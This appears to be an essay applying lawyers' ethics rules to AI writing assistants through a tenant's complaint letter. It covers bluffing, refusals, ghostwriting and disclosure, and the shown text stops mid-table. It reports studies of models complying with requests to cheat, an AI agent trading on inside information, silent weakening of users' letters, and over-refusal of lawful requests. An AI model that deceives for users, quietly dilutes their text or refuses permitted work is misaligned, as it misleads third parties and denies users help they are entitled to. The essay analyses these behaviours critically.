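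The rule is strictest about evidence. A lawyer must refuse to offer evidence that the lawyer knows is false, whatever the client wants. A lawyer who learns of the falsehood only afterwards should object to the client in private and ask for help in correcting it. If the client refuses and withdrawing would not undo the damage, the lawyer must tell the court, even if this reveals a confidence. The duty lasts until an appeal court affirms the final judgment or the time for review runs out. The comments acknowledge that the client may feel betrayed, lose the case and face prosecution for perjury, but the alternative would be for the lawyer to help deceive the court. The D.C. Bar explains, however, that a lawyer in the District of Columbia need not correct an earlier statement to a court if doing so would disclose information that Rule 1.6 protects.

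Doubt does not trigger these duties. Lawyers should resolve doubts about evidence in the client's favour, but they "cannot ignore an obvious falsehood". They may refuse to offer evidence they reasonably believe is false, unless it is a criminal defendant's own testimony. They also don't personally vouch for everything in a court document, because these documents ordinarily present the client's assertions.

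The rule requires even more when the judge will hear only one side. If the tenant applies for an emergency repair order without the landlord present, her lawyer must tell the judge all the material facts, including the engineer's wasted visit, because nobody else in the room would mention it.

Rule 3.3 does not bind software, but an assistant that drafts court papers can follow most of it by refusing to write what it knows to be false and urging the user to correct earlier errors. Reporting the user to the court would be harder to justify. The comments to the rule justify a lawyer's duty to disclose partly by saying that clients should clearly understand in advance that their lawyer will act on it. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help with a form has no such understanding, and the chatbot may have misread the facts.

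### Posturing in negotiations

The comments to Rule 4.1 exclude some statements from the category of material fact, including estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept, because of "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". The ABA's ethics committee explained the exception in Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), which the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) quotes at length. Under the opinion, a plaintiff who would take $150 may insist on $200, and a buyer may overstate its confidence that it could find another supplier. The committee calls such remarks "posturing" or "puffing" and tolerates them because the other side would not ordinarily be justified in relying on them.

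An employer's lawyer makes a false statement of material fact by telling a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost $20. So does a lawyer who invents documents or an eyewitness. According to Spahn's summary, a lawyer may say that a client does not wish to settle for more than $50, but may not say that the company's board has formally rejected any higher amount if it has not. Both statements could persuade an opponent to accept $50, but only the second is a claim that a particular event happened.

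The Texas Center for Legal Ethics tested its readers on the distinction. Jerry, a lawyer for a parts supplier, makes five inaccurate statements in settlement talks. He says his client cannot accept a discount above $10,000, although the client has authorised $17,500. He calls a terrible witness excellent, and he says precedent supports far lower damages than the other side claims, although he knows the other side is probably right. The Center considers these three statements acceptable. It objects to the other two, that the witness will blame the other company's employee and that a new customer may soon use up his client's capacity, because someone could disprove them.

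Only 28 of 179 respondents chose the correct answer from six options, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing. The page does not give the number of lawyers among them. The page's answer is also debatable, since Jerry's claim about precedent comes close to a knowingly false statement of law, which Rule 4.1 also forbids. An assistant that treated "puffing" as a general permission to exaggerate would be relying on a distinction that the profession itself finds hard to draw.

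### Wrongs committed on orders

If the tenant tells her neighbour to write "three weeks" and he does, her instruction is no defence for him. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent who commits a tort that harms a third party, such as fraud, is liable even if the principal authorised the act. The tenant may be liable too. The neighbour also has no duty to follow her instruction, because the duty of obedience in section 8.09 covers only lawful instructions.

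Lawyers work under a similar rule. Rule 5.2(a), as reprinted by ACC, binds a lawyer to the professional rules even when the lawyer acts at another person's direction. But the order can be evidence of what the lawyer knew. For example, a junior lawyer who files a frivolous document for a supervisor breaks the rules only if the junior knew it was frivolous. When an ethical question is reasonably arguable, the junior may follow the supervisor's reasonable answer.

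The tenant isn't a supervising lawyer, but an assistant could defer to her similarly. If the heating failed on a Monday night and she counts Monday as the first day, the assistant can use her count. It can't turn nine days into 21 because she asks it to. Section 7.01 gives the landlord no claim against software, but as a standard of conduct it means that the user's order doesn't excuse the assistant.

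Under Rule 5.1, a supervising lawyer who knows that a subordinate misrepresented something to an opponent in a negotiation must help correct the false impression. Similarly, if the tenant's assistant passes the correspondence to another AI agent and finds that the agent has told the landlord "three weeks", the assistant should stop using that claim and tell the tenant that the landlord needs the right figure.

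### From emphasis to invention

Strengthening can mean anything from choosing a good opening to inventing a lawyer. Suppose the tenant asks for a persuasive letter. She has told the assistant that she reported the fault on the first day, hasn't checked her lease, and has no lawyer. Each sentence below is harder to justify than the one before it.

| Kind of strengthening | Sentence in the letter | May the assistant write it? |
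|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best true arguments | "I reported this on the first day, and the heating has now been off for nine." | Yes |
| Firmer tone | "Nine days without heating is unacceptable." | Yes, if she wants a firm letter |
| Confident opinion | "I think any reasonable landlord would have fixed this by now." | Yes, if she thinks so |
| Overstated certainty | "You are in breach of the lease, and any court would agree." | Not until someone has checked |
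| Invented fact | "The heating has been off for three weeks, and my lawyer has reviewed the lease." | No |
| False threat | "I will leave unless you fix it by Friday", when she has decided to stay | No |

The first three sentences contain nothing false. The landlord may dislike the tone, but he has no right to a gentle letter. Rule 4.4 limits only pressure that has no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone. One angry letter about a broken boiler has an obvious purpose, but sending it every ten minutes through the night would be hard to defend.

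Lawyers' habits are least useful as a guide to overstated certainty. The Bar Association of San Francisco treats "no jury is going to believe your witness" as puffery, since the opposing lawyer is unlikely to rely on it. But a landlord who reads that any court would side with his tenant may not know how much to discount the claim, and he might reasonably think she has taken legal advice. The assistant can offer to read the lease, or write "I believe this is a breach" if the tenant believes it.

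Models are also likely to make a claim sound more certain without being asked, as the added confidence in Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests. In an opinion piece, this mainly misrepresents the writer, but in a claim about the law, it can mislead the reader about what the law requires.

"Three weeks" is false, material and easy to disprove. It could make the landlord pay for an emergency call-out or offer a larger rent reduction than he otherwise would. It could also hurt the tenant, because if the landlord has a record of her first complaint, he will have reason to doubt the rest of the letter. The claim about the lawyer is also false. It would lead the landlord to believe that a professional has looked at the lease and that the tenant is ready to pay for a dispute. "I am considering getting legal advice" would put some of the same pressure on him honestly, if she is considering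 it.

A threat is harder to check, since its truth depends on what the tenant intends. If she will leave unless the landlord fixes the heating by Friday, the threat is honest, however harsh it sounds. If she has told the assistant that she would never move, it is a bluff. Even if the exception for settlement intentions covers the bluff, as a lawyer might argue, a landlord who believes it might advertise the flat, which he would not do just because she asked for a lot of compensation. When the assistant can't tell whether she would leave, it can ask her.

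In the last three cases, the assistant should tell her what it has left out and why.

### When people delegate dishonesty

Few users will dictate a lie word for word; more often they will name a goal and leave the method to the assistant. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether delegating this way makes people more willing to cheat and whether machines comply.

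In the first study, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. Of those who had to specify what it should report for each number, about 75% chose honest rules. Of those who trained it by picking a set of example reports, about half were honest. Of those who only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were similar among those who did.

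The dial let people ask for the profits of lying without mentioning a lie. "Get my heating fixed, whatever it takes" similarly lets a user ask for a result without mentioning the method. But the machine in the game could increase the payout only by misreporting, whereas an assistant has honest ways to persuade a landlord. So a user who sets a goal hasn't indicated that she wants falsehoods, and an assistant has no good reason to assume she does. Köbis and colleagues mention a real review-writing tool that a regulator sanctioned for turning users' vague guidance into specific false claims. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents pursuing profit spontaneously engaged in insider trading.

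In the third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and recruited another 975 to act as the human agents, with a financial incentive to comply. When the principal wanted full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. Machines complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions.

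The difference came mostly from the agents. In the die game, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. The gap was small in the tax game, where people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans to declare 85.0%. A tenant's neighbour might refuse to write "three weeks", and the tenant loses that check when she uses software that complies.

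Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the task's result is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting it. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best, but it did not always stop the cheating. The general reminder, which is closest to the broad values that developers publish, was less effective. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to correct.

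These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor estimate of how current assistants behave. The tasks involved small sums and simple numbers, with no landlord who might reply or check the facts. The mechanism probably still applies, because users can still give vague goals and leave an assistant to decide which methods those goals permit.

### Whether an assistant may bluff

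Suppose the landlord fixes the heating and offers to compensate the tenant for the cold days. She would accept £120 but hopes for £200. The assistant can ask for £200 without mentioning that she would accept £120. The dispute is over whether it may write, "I won't accept less than £200."

Lawyers have never agreed on what they owe the other side in a negotiation. An article from the State Bar of Arizona describes three groups of commentators. Some think lawyers should act in good faith and refuse unconscionably unfair results even when they favour the client. Others think deception is inherent in negotiation and a zealous advocate should use it within the law. A third group falls in between. Todd, in a column on legal ethics, observes that the statements Rule 4.1 permits are at best less than forthright and at worst false.

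The best defence of bluffing is that it deceives nobody who knows the conventions. A discussion published by Catholic Bridge imagines a lawyer whose client would pay $17,000 if necessary. Asked whether the client would pay that much, the lawyer replies that "something like eleven would be more like it". On this view, the reply asserts only that the client would pay at least $11,000, because the other lawyer could fairly complain if the client then refused to settle for that amount, but not on learning that the client had been willing to go higher.

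That works for a vague counter-offer, which is hardly a lie. But "I won't accept less than £200" is a definite claim, and it is harmless only if the landlord understands it as an opening position. A landlord who lets out one flat may take it literally. Rule 4.3 similarly protects people without lawyers. A lawyer dealing with them may not pretend to be neutral and must make reasonable efforts to correct misunderstandings about the lawyer's role.

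There are further reasons to hold an assistant to a stricter standard than a lawyer. A lawyer who goes too far risks discipline and a reputation for lying, while the assistant risks neither. One model also writes for many people, so if landlords learn that its final offers are never final, a tenant who really can't accept less than £200 will have no way to convince them. Minnesota removed the word "material" from its rule, and its lawyers still represent clients, which shows that a profession can work under a stricter standard. Those lawyers may still rely on the conventions of negotiation, though, when deciding what counts as a fact.

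The obvious objection is that the stricter standard is unfair to people with less money, since a landlord might hire a lawyer who is allowed to bluff while the tenant can afford only an assistant that isn't. But the tenant loses less than it seems, because the assistant can still keep her limit secret. Refusing to answer may itself reveal something, though. If the assistant says "that is her lowest figure" whenever this is true and declines to comment whenever it is false, the landlord will soon learn that declining means she would accept less. The assistant can avoid this by declining to discuss her limit in every negotiation, whether or not the current offer has reached it.

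This makes the stricter standard workable when the assistant chooses the words. The standard is less convincing when the tenant has written "I won't accept less than £200" herself and asks the assistant only to check the spelling. By convention, anyone who haggles can make such a statement. Only she can decide the lowest amount she will accept, and she may still stick to £200.

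## When the assistant should decline to speak for the user

An assistant that won't write "three weeks" can leave out that claim and finish the tenant's letter to the landlord, or it can refuse to write the letter at all. Lawyers face the same choice, and their rules distinguish between work they must decline and work they may decline.

### What lawyers must refuse and what they may

Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to advise or assist a client in conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Under the comments in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015), a lawyer must not draft or deliver documents that the lawyer knows are fraudulent, or suggest how to conceal the wrongdoing. But the lawyer may give an honest opinion about what would happen if the client went ahead. An assistant could likewise explain to the tenant what might happen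 to her if she made a false claim, but it couldn't write the claim or advise her on how to avoid being caught.

Under Rule 3.1, a lawyer may not bring a case or argue a point without a basis in law and fact "that is not frivolous", but a good-faith argument for changing the law is enough. As *The Ethical Prohibition Against Pursuing Frivolous Claims and Lawyers' Duty to Investigate* points out, the rule's title refers to "meritorious" claims, but its text doesn't limit lawyers to those. A lawyer may argue a case that will probably lose. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 3.1. Meritorious Claims and Contentions* also lets the lawyer for someone facing prison or confinement in an institution make the other side prove every element of its case.

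An assistant has no reason to be stricter about a letter than courts are about a lawsuit. If a tenant thinks nine cold days entitle her to a month's free rent, the assistant can tell her she is unlikely to get it and then ask for it in her name.

Rule 1.16, reproduced in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, covers when a lawyer must or may stop representing a client. A lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the professional rules, or if the client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained the limits on what help a lawyer can give. A lawyer may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with, or for any reason if withdrawing would not materially harm the client. A lawyer who withdraws must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving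 notice, allowing time to find another lawyer and handing over papers.

The clause about persistent clients dates from 2023, when the American Bar Association (ABA) was worried about lawyers who unwittingly helped to launder money. According to a comment in the ABA's *Revised Resolution* (2023), a lawyer need not leave just because a client suggests something improper, since the client may be hoping that the lawyer is free to do it. So the tenant's first request for "three weeks" calls for an explanation, and the assistant can go on helping her. The comment also says that how deeply a lawyer should inquire depends on the risk, so the tenant need not prove that her radiators are cold to make a routine repair complaint.

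### Refusing one statement and keeping the client

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986) concerns a lawyer who refused to help his client add one claim to his testimony. Emmanuel Whiteside had stabbed Calvin Love to death and claimed self-defence. He told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he was convinced Love had a gun but had not seen one. About a week before the trial, he said for the first time that he had seen something "metallic" in Love's hand. When Robinson asked about this, Whiteside answered, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

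Robinson told Whiteside that this would be perjury, and that self-defence required only a reasonable belief that he was in danger. Robinson said he would tell the court and seek to withdraw if Whiteside testified to it anyway. Whiteside left the claim out. Robinson then supported the defence with evidence he had no reason to think false. Love had been seen with a sawn-off shotgun on other occasions, the police search might have been careless, and Love's family had cleared the apartment soon afterwards.

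The jury convicted Whiteside of second-degree murder, and he argued that Robinson had deprived him of effective counsel. All nine justices ruled against him. The majority said that Robinson had "at most, deprived Whiteside of his contemplated perjury".

Robinson refused to use the false detail but found other support for the point it was meant to prove. An assistant can do the same for the tenant. She wants to write "three weeks" because she fears the landlord won't take nine days seriously. The assistant can ask how cold the flat gets at night, whether anyone there is ill or very young, and how often she has already complained. True answers may strengthen her letter more than the false number.

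Robinson had good reason to think that Whiteside was lying, and four justices warned against refusing on weaker grounds. Justice Blackmun noted that Robinson had accepted parts of Whiteside's account that seemed implausible but were not clearly false. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a lawyer told the judge that she believed her client would lie. The client never testified, and an appeals court later found no evidence for her belief. Justice Stevens added that an honest witness may remember a detail late. The assistant should normally accept the correction if the tenant says that she has checked her messages and the heating failed three weeks ago, but it has no such reason to change the figure if she says that "three weeks" just sounds better.

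The majority also described a compromise that the ABA had once considered. The lawyer would let the client tell the false story unaided and leave it out of the closing argument, which might signal to the judge that the lawyer didn't believe it. Most courts rejected the idea. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it included "three weeks" in a deliberately weak letter, because the landlord would still read a false claim and the tenant would have a worse letter.

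### Barristers and the cab-rank rule

American lawyers in private practice can usually turn away clients whose views they dislike, but barristers, the specialist advocates of England and Wales, have less freedom. The cab-rank rule, reprinted in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023), requires self-employed barristers to accept suitable instructions from a professional client, typically a solicitor, whatever they think of the character, cause or guilt of the person they would represent. The barristers' regulator, the Bar Standards Board (2023), says the rule is meant to ensure that everyone can have access to legal advice. A related rule forbids barristers to withhold their services because they or the public find a client's opinions unacceptable.

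A barrister who must take a case does not have to say everything the client wants. *Part 2*, the Bar Standards Board's code of conduct, bars a barrister from drafting a contention that is not properly arguable or alleging fraud without reasonably credible material. A barrister may not hold back merely because they disbelieve the client, since judging whether the client is telling the truth is not their job. If a client privately confesses but pleads not guilty, the barrister may test the prosecution's evidence but may not put forward an alibi. A barrister who stops acting without the client's consent must clearly explain why.

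Thomas Erskine famously defended this tradition in 1792, while representing Thomas Paine. He said that an advocate who refuses a case because of what he thinks of the charge or the defence "assumes the character of the Judge". Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?* quotes him with approval for serious criminal cases, but questions how much the rule helps where nobody's liberty is at stake. It also notes that the Bar Council strongly discouraged English barristers from defending the accused at Nuremberg.

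The rule may also be weaker than it sounds. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, has said barristers can easily avoid it by citing a full diary or an inadequate fee, because clients have little way to check. According to Legal Futures' *"Relatively straightforward" for barristers to avoid cab-rank rule*, the board thought the rule had "rarely, if ever, been enforced". However, a report published by the Bar Standards Board found no real disadvantages to the rule and recommended keeping it.

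The cab-rank rule's most awkward exception for AI assistants covers people who approach a barrister directly. Legal Futures' *"Complete backing" for not extending cab-rank rule to public access work* reports that everyone who responded to a consultation opposed extending the rule to these clients, because barristers might then give up such work. Nearly all of an assistant's users come directly, so the rule as written would protect few of them. But the reason for the exception hardly applies to assistants, since a company that already serves millions of people directly is unlikely to stop because some of them hold unpopular opinions.

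### Arguing a view the assistant would reject

Suppose a man on the tenant's street wants a letter urging the council to reject a homeless shelter there. He has said nothing false, but the model would favour the shelter if asked for its opinion. Legal philosophers disagree about why a representative may argue for a client who seems to be in the wrong, and their reasons have different consequences for this letter.

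Charles Fried, in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), compared the lawyer to a friend with a limited purpose. People may put their friends' interests ahead of strangers', and he thought lawyers may do the same for clients within the law. But he distinguished unfairness in the law itself, which a lawyer may use to a client's advantage, from personal wrongs such as lying. The man would therefore get a persuasive letter without invented crime figures. Fried also let lawyers choose their clients, as people choose their friends, so his argument does not give the man a right to the assistant's help. The comparison also fits less well when the same model writes for both the man and the shelter's charity.

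David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) rejects the excuse that a lawyer was only doing a job. For Luban, a role can justify an act only as far as the institution behind the role is justified. He thinks the adversary system is a good reason to defend accused people fiercely, because they face the power of the state, but a poor reason to harm others in most civil cases. When an assistant writes a letter for a user, there may be no opponent to answer it and no judge to weigh it. The assistant therefore has even less of an institution behind it than a lawyer does, and the user's request alone is not enough to justify what it writes.

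The man's letter still passes Luban's test, because a council that consults residents needs to hear from those who object. A letter meant to frighten the shelter's staff would fail. Luban would also have lawyers argue with their clients about right and wrong, and sometimes refuse on moral grounds. Such refusals seem safer when thousands of lawyers with different consciences each decide than when one developer decides for everybody.

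Daniel Markovits takes almost the opposite view in *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008). He argues that the lawyer's distinctive virtue is fidelity, which means setting aside one's own judgment to give the client a voice. He borrows Keats's phrase "negative capability" for this self-effacement. An assistant that followed this view would write what the man would have written if he had the skill, and keep its doubts out of the text. Markovits thinks fidelity compromises lawyers' integrity, since by ordinary standards their work involves lying and cheating. It is far from clear that software would be similarly compromised. But he justifies fidelity partly because it helps people accept the outcome of a legal process, and a letter to a council is only loosely connected to one.

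In *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), W. Bradley Wendel argues that a lawyer owes loyalty to the client's legal entitlements. People disagree deeply about justice, and the law gives them a settlement they can live under. A lawyer who withholds what the law allows a client because of a private moral objection reopens that settlement. By this reasoning, the assistant should ask whether the man may lawfully say this to the council, and he may. The weakness of this test is that the law permits a good deal of cruelty and, in some countries, forbids criticism of the government.

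Wendel's question is the best starting point for an assistant with many users, because it does not depend on the model's opinions. Luban's is still needed for lawful messages whose main purpose is to hurt somebody. Under the Massachusetts comments, lawyers should similarly reject requests for "abusive tactics". Neither principle gives the assistant a reason to accept the man's request and then argue his case badly.

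### Four ways to respond

Suppose the tenant asks for a letter that calls the landlord useless and demands a repair this week. The assistant might respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What she receives | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The letter she asked for | Ordinary lawful requests |
| Compliance with private advice | The same letter, and a note to her that the insult may delay the repair | Lawful requests with a risk she may have missed |
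| Open partial refusal | A letter without one element, and a note saying what is missing and why | One element is deceptive, unlawful or abusive |
| Silent dilution | A milder letter with no deadline, presented as what she asked for | Never |

"Useless" is rude, but it is her opinion of someone who has left her without heating, so the second response suits her request. If she had also asked for "three weeks", the third would be right. Refusing the whole letter makes sense only when nothing worth sending would remain, as when it demands money for an invented injury.

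Silent dilution resembles partial compliance, a category in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studies how people react when AI models hold back. A partially compliant model gives general information that the user can't act on, without any sign of refusal, which creates "an illusion of compliance". The paper compares this with direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection and full compliance, and counts it as a form of refusal in its user study.

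### Whether a toned-down draft is better than nothing

The main argument against silent dilution is that it keeps the user from doing anything about it. A tenant who knows that the assistant won't write a sentence can write it herself, try another assistant or call the landlord. If she doesn't know, she has no reason to do any of these. She can read the draft, but she can't compare it with the letter she should have received. She may not edit it either, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited. If the assistant sends the letter itself, she may find out only when nobody comes in response.

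Still, a diluted letter sometimes leaves the user better off than a refusal. If she writes little English and the flat is freezing, even a letter asking for an engineer "when convenient" might bring one, while sending nothing won't. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* also reacted less negatively to partial compliance than to flat refusals. Their reactions are weaker evidence about letters, because a person can be happy with a draft and still be harmed when the landlord reads it.

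The assistant can give the tenant the same mild draft and add, "I have left out your deadline." She still gets a useful draft, and she can put the deadline back. So although a toned-down letter's usefulness is a reason to offer it, it doesn't justify hiding the change.

If the assistant explains in detail what it left out of a message, a user who means harm might use the explanation to fill the gap, as when someone is trying to trick a pensioner out of her savings. In such cases, the assistant can refuse without giving details and still be honest. More generally, it should reserve notes for changes to the user's position, because notes about minor edits such as punctuation would be tiresome.

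### How often models refuse or weaken lawful requests

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which analyses how models word refusals, found that about 90% were explicit. None of the models hedged, and on average only 3% of refusals began with an explanation. Such directness at least lets users know they have been refused, although a barrister who explained so little would break their professional code. The other 10% are more worrying, and a letter that a model wrote but weakened might not count as a refusal.

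Refusals on contested topics seem to depend on how the user raises the topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models on 38 topics with three user personas, for 114 conversations in each set. When the user asked directly, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7.9% and Gemini 3.1 Flash in 7.0%. When the user argued for a position, no model refused more than 1% of the time. Llama was also inconsistent, refusing all three personas on only three topics. Although these conversations were not requests for letters, they suggest that users who state a position are less likely to be refused than users who ask for the model's position.

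Unannounced changes are harder to count. In Liu and colleagues' test, 8.2% of opinions came back as neutral with gemma-3n-E4B, and 1.5% or fewer did with each of the other eight models. Reversals were sometimes more common. When GPT-5.4 was told to check its work as an impartial third party, 25.2% of "agree" messages came back as disagreement, up from 7.6% without those instructions. Medium reasoning effort reduced this to 1.0%. The figures include errors in reading the arguments as well as in writing them, so they overstate how often a user would have received a letter for the wrong side.

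Liao and colleagues' peer-review test is stronger evidence that current models weaken text, although its prompts encouraged some caution. None of these studies asked models to write a lawful letter expressing an unpopular view and counted how often they complied, refused openly, or weakened the letter without saying so. Without such a test, a low refusal rate is poor evidence that users with unpopular views are getting the letters they ask for.

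### When a few models write for almost everyone

A lawyer who refuses a client does limited damage because there are other lawyers. Suppose each lawyer in a town independently has a 30% chance of refusing the man who opposes the shelter. The chance that ten in a row refuse him is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if he tries ten writing apps that all run on one model, and that model's policy rules out his letter, all ten will refuse. Switching to another developer's model may not help much either, since IssueBench (Röttger, Hackenburg and others) found that different models lean in remarkably similar directions.

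He can still write the letter himself, so the policy hasn't silenced him. But it is hardest on people who struggle to write, for example because they have dyslexia or are working in a second language. It could also mislead the council, which might receive forty fluent letters in favour of the shelter and five clumsy ones against. It would be worse if the models softened every objection without telling the users, because the council would read mild letters from furious people and conclude that the street's residents don't much mind.

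The case for something like the cab-rank rule therefore gets stronger as fewer models do more of the writing. A general-purpose assistant that serves a large share of the public should not refuse to write a lawful letter because its developer or most people find the opinion objectionable. A specialised service can be narrower, as long as it tells people what it covers.

Companies would to some extent have to help with opinions they find vile, and they could object to that. But barristers accept the same burden without endorsing their clients, and the cab-rank rule doesn't make them write insults or falsehoods. Some users can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, on their own computers. That is an alternative for a programmer, but probably not for someone who needs help writing to the council.

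Exemptions would still need monitoring. An assistant could cite "safety" the way a barrister can cite a full diary, giving a reason that the person turned away can't check. But outsiders can test a model in a way they can't test a barrister, by sending it the same request a thousand times, with the opinion reversed in half of them, and seeing whether it refuses one side more often.

### The tenant who insists

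The tenant has asked for a firm letter that demands a repair this week. She wants it to say that the heating has been off for three weeks. The assistant reminds her that she said nine days, and she replies that he'll never come out for nine days, so it should just write three weeks. An acceptable response would be:

> I won't write "three weeks", because you've told me it has been nine days and your landlord would rely on the figure. He may also have your first message, which would give him reason to doubt the rest. If nine days is wrong, I can correct it once you tell me when the heating went off. I've kept everything else you asked for: "The heating in my flat has been off for nine days. I reported it on the first day, and it still isn't working. This is unacceptable. Send someone to fix it this week. If you don't, I will probably leave when my lease ends." If the cold has made anyone ill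 or cost you money, I can add that too.

She might change "nine days" to "three weeks" herself before she sends the letter. The assistant can't prevent that, but it should refuse if she asks it to send the altered version from her account. It shouldn't secretly write to the landlord to correct her, and it should still help her answer him when he replies.

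## Ghostwriting, user approval and disclosure

The tenant reads the assistant's letter, decides it is good enough, and sends it to the landlord from her own account. The message carries her name, but she chose almost none of the words. Speechwriters, medical editors, lawyers and interpreters have reached different answers about when one person's words can count as another's, and whether the audience should know.

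### Speeches and medical articles

Presidents and company chairs routinely read out speeches that somebody else drafted. Ernest Bormann, an American scholar of speech, thought this was wrong. In "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961), he argued that voters get to know candidates partly through how they talk, so a speech deceives voters about the person they are choosing if its dry humour and subtle thinking are the writer's.

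Defenders of speechwriting reply that it deceives hardly anyone, because audiences know that busy leaders have writers. The writer starts from the leader's views and tries to sound like the leader, who can change the text and has to answer for it afterwards. This is a good reply for commitments, because a president who reads out a promise to cut taxes has made that promise, whoever wrote the words. It is weaker for character, because a listener who admires the leader's jokes is admiring the writer's work. Bormann's objection is also stronger when the audience doesn't expect a ghostwriter, as with a candidate for a parish council.

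Medical journals are much stricter. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which reserve authorship for people who contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft the article or revise it critically, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. Approving someone else's finished article is therefore not enough. Anyone who helped only with the writing belongs in the acknowledgements, and editors regard hiding such a writer as misconduct.

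In 2008, Joseph Ross and colleagues published an analysis of court documents from lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller Merck had sold. The documents described Merck employees preparing articles, sometimes with publishing companies, and then recruiting academics to be named as the authors. A doctor reading such an article, however well written, would have taken it for an independent expert's judgment of the drug. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has since added that a chatbot cannot be an author, because it cannot be responsible for the work, and that authors should disclose how they used one.

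### Lawyers who draft but don't sign

A related problem arises in American courts when someone who can't afford full representation pays a lawyer only to draft the papers, then signs and files them "pro se" (without a lawyer). The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), better known as Formal Opinion 07-446, allows lawyers to give this help without telling the court or the other side. It replaced a 1978 opinion that required telling the court that a lawyer had helped, but not who the lawyer was.

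In the opinion, the association's ethics committee considered whether the hidden help is material. Judges read pro se papers leniently, so critics worry that a litigant with a secret lawyer gets help from both the lawyer and the judge. The committee answered that effective drafting makes a lawyer's involvement obvious, while ineffective drafting gives the litigant no unfair advantage. It also thought that a lawyer who doesn't sign the papers makes no statement to the court and so isn't being dishonest, unless the client claims to have had no legal help and the lawyer shares responsibility for that claim.

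Many judges disagree. According to Slomowitz (2014), courts that acknowledge the possibility of ghostwriting disapprove of it, citing the lawyer's duty of candor and the rules on appearing in a case. In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), a federal appeals court treated it as misconduct. Another federal appeals court later declined to discipline Fengling Liu, a New York lawyer, for ghostwriting, citing the ABA's opinion among others. Ghostwriting can also hurt a litigant's case. In Virginia, a trial court dismissed Carolyn Walker's malpractice suit against her eye surgeon, with no chance to refile, after learning that a lawyer had helped her prepare it.

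State and local bodies also disagree about disclosure. The North Carolina State Bar permits undisclosed help unless a law or court order requires disclosure. In 1987, the New York City Bar proposed marking ghostwritten papers "Prepared by Counsel", according to New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*. A professional rule quoted in *Ghostwriting Controversy* requires a similar label. By the end of 2006, Colorado required the lawyer's name, address, telephone number and registration number.

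Opinion 713 of the New Jersey Advisory Committee on Professional Ethics, issued after a 2007 federal decision on ghostwriting, required disclosure in only two situations. The first was when the lawyer, not the litigant, effectively controlled the wording of the papers and the conduct of the case. The second was when the litigant hid the lawyer's help as a tactic, to get the court's leniency as well as that help.

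Part of the ABA's argument has weakened. In 2007, a judge who read a well-written pleading from an unrepresented tenant could guess that a lawyer had written it. Now the tenant might have used a chatbot, so the judge can tell little from the quality of the writing about who helped. The other part still holds, because leniency exists to help judges find a claim in a confusing document, and a clear document doesn't need it. But a lawyer who drafts in secret has at least studied the law and risks discipline for misusing it. When an assistant drafts the tenant's court papers, she is the only signer who can be held to account, so she needs to read them more carefully than she would a letter about a boiler.

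### Interpreters

Court interpreters have the least freedom. The standards for interpreters in American federal courts require a complete and accurate rendering, with nothing added, omitted or altered. Interpreters must also preserve the speaker's level of language, so they may not turn a witness's "nah" into "No, sir".

In a study reported in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors recordings of interpreted testimony that differed in politeness but not in facts. Those who heard the more polite version thought better of the witness. An interpreter who tidies up a witness's speech may therefore change whether a jury believes the testimony.

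Everyone in a courtroom can see the interpreter, so the help is disclosed. But a witness who can't check the English has to trust the interpreter not to change anything, whereas a president can approve a speechwriter's changes. Similarly, if a tenant who can't read Polish calls nine days without heating "a joke", an assistant's Polish translation should be just as rude, because she won't notice if it's softened.

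### What the audience relies on

These practices differ mainly in what the audience uses the words for, and in whether the principal can check them.

| Practice | What the audience relies on | Can the principal check the words? | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | The speaker's commitments | Yes | No disclosure |
| Medical article | An independent expert's judgment | Yes | Name the authors and acknowledge any writers |
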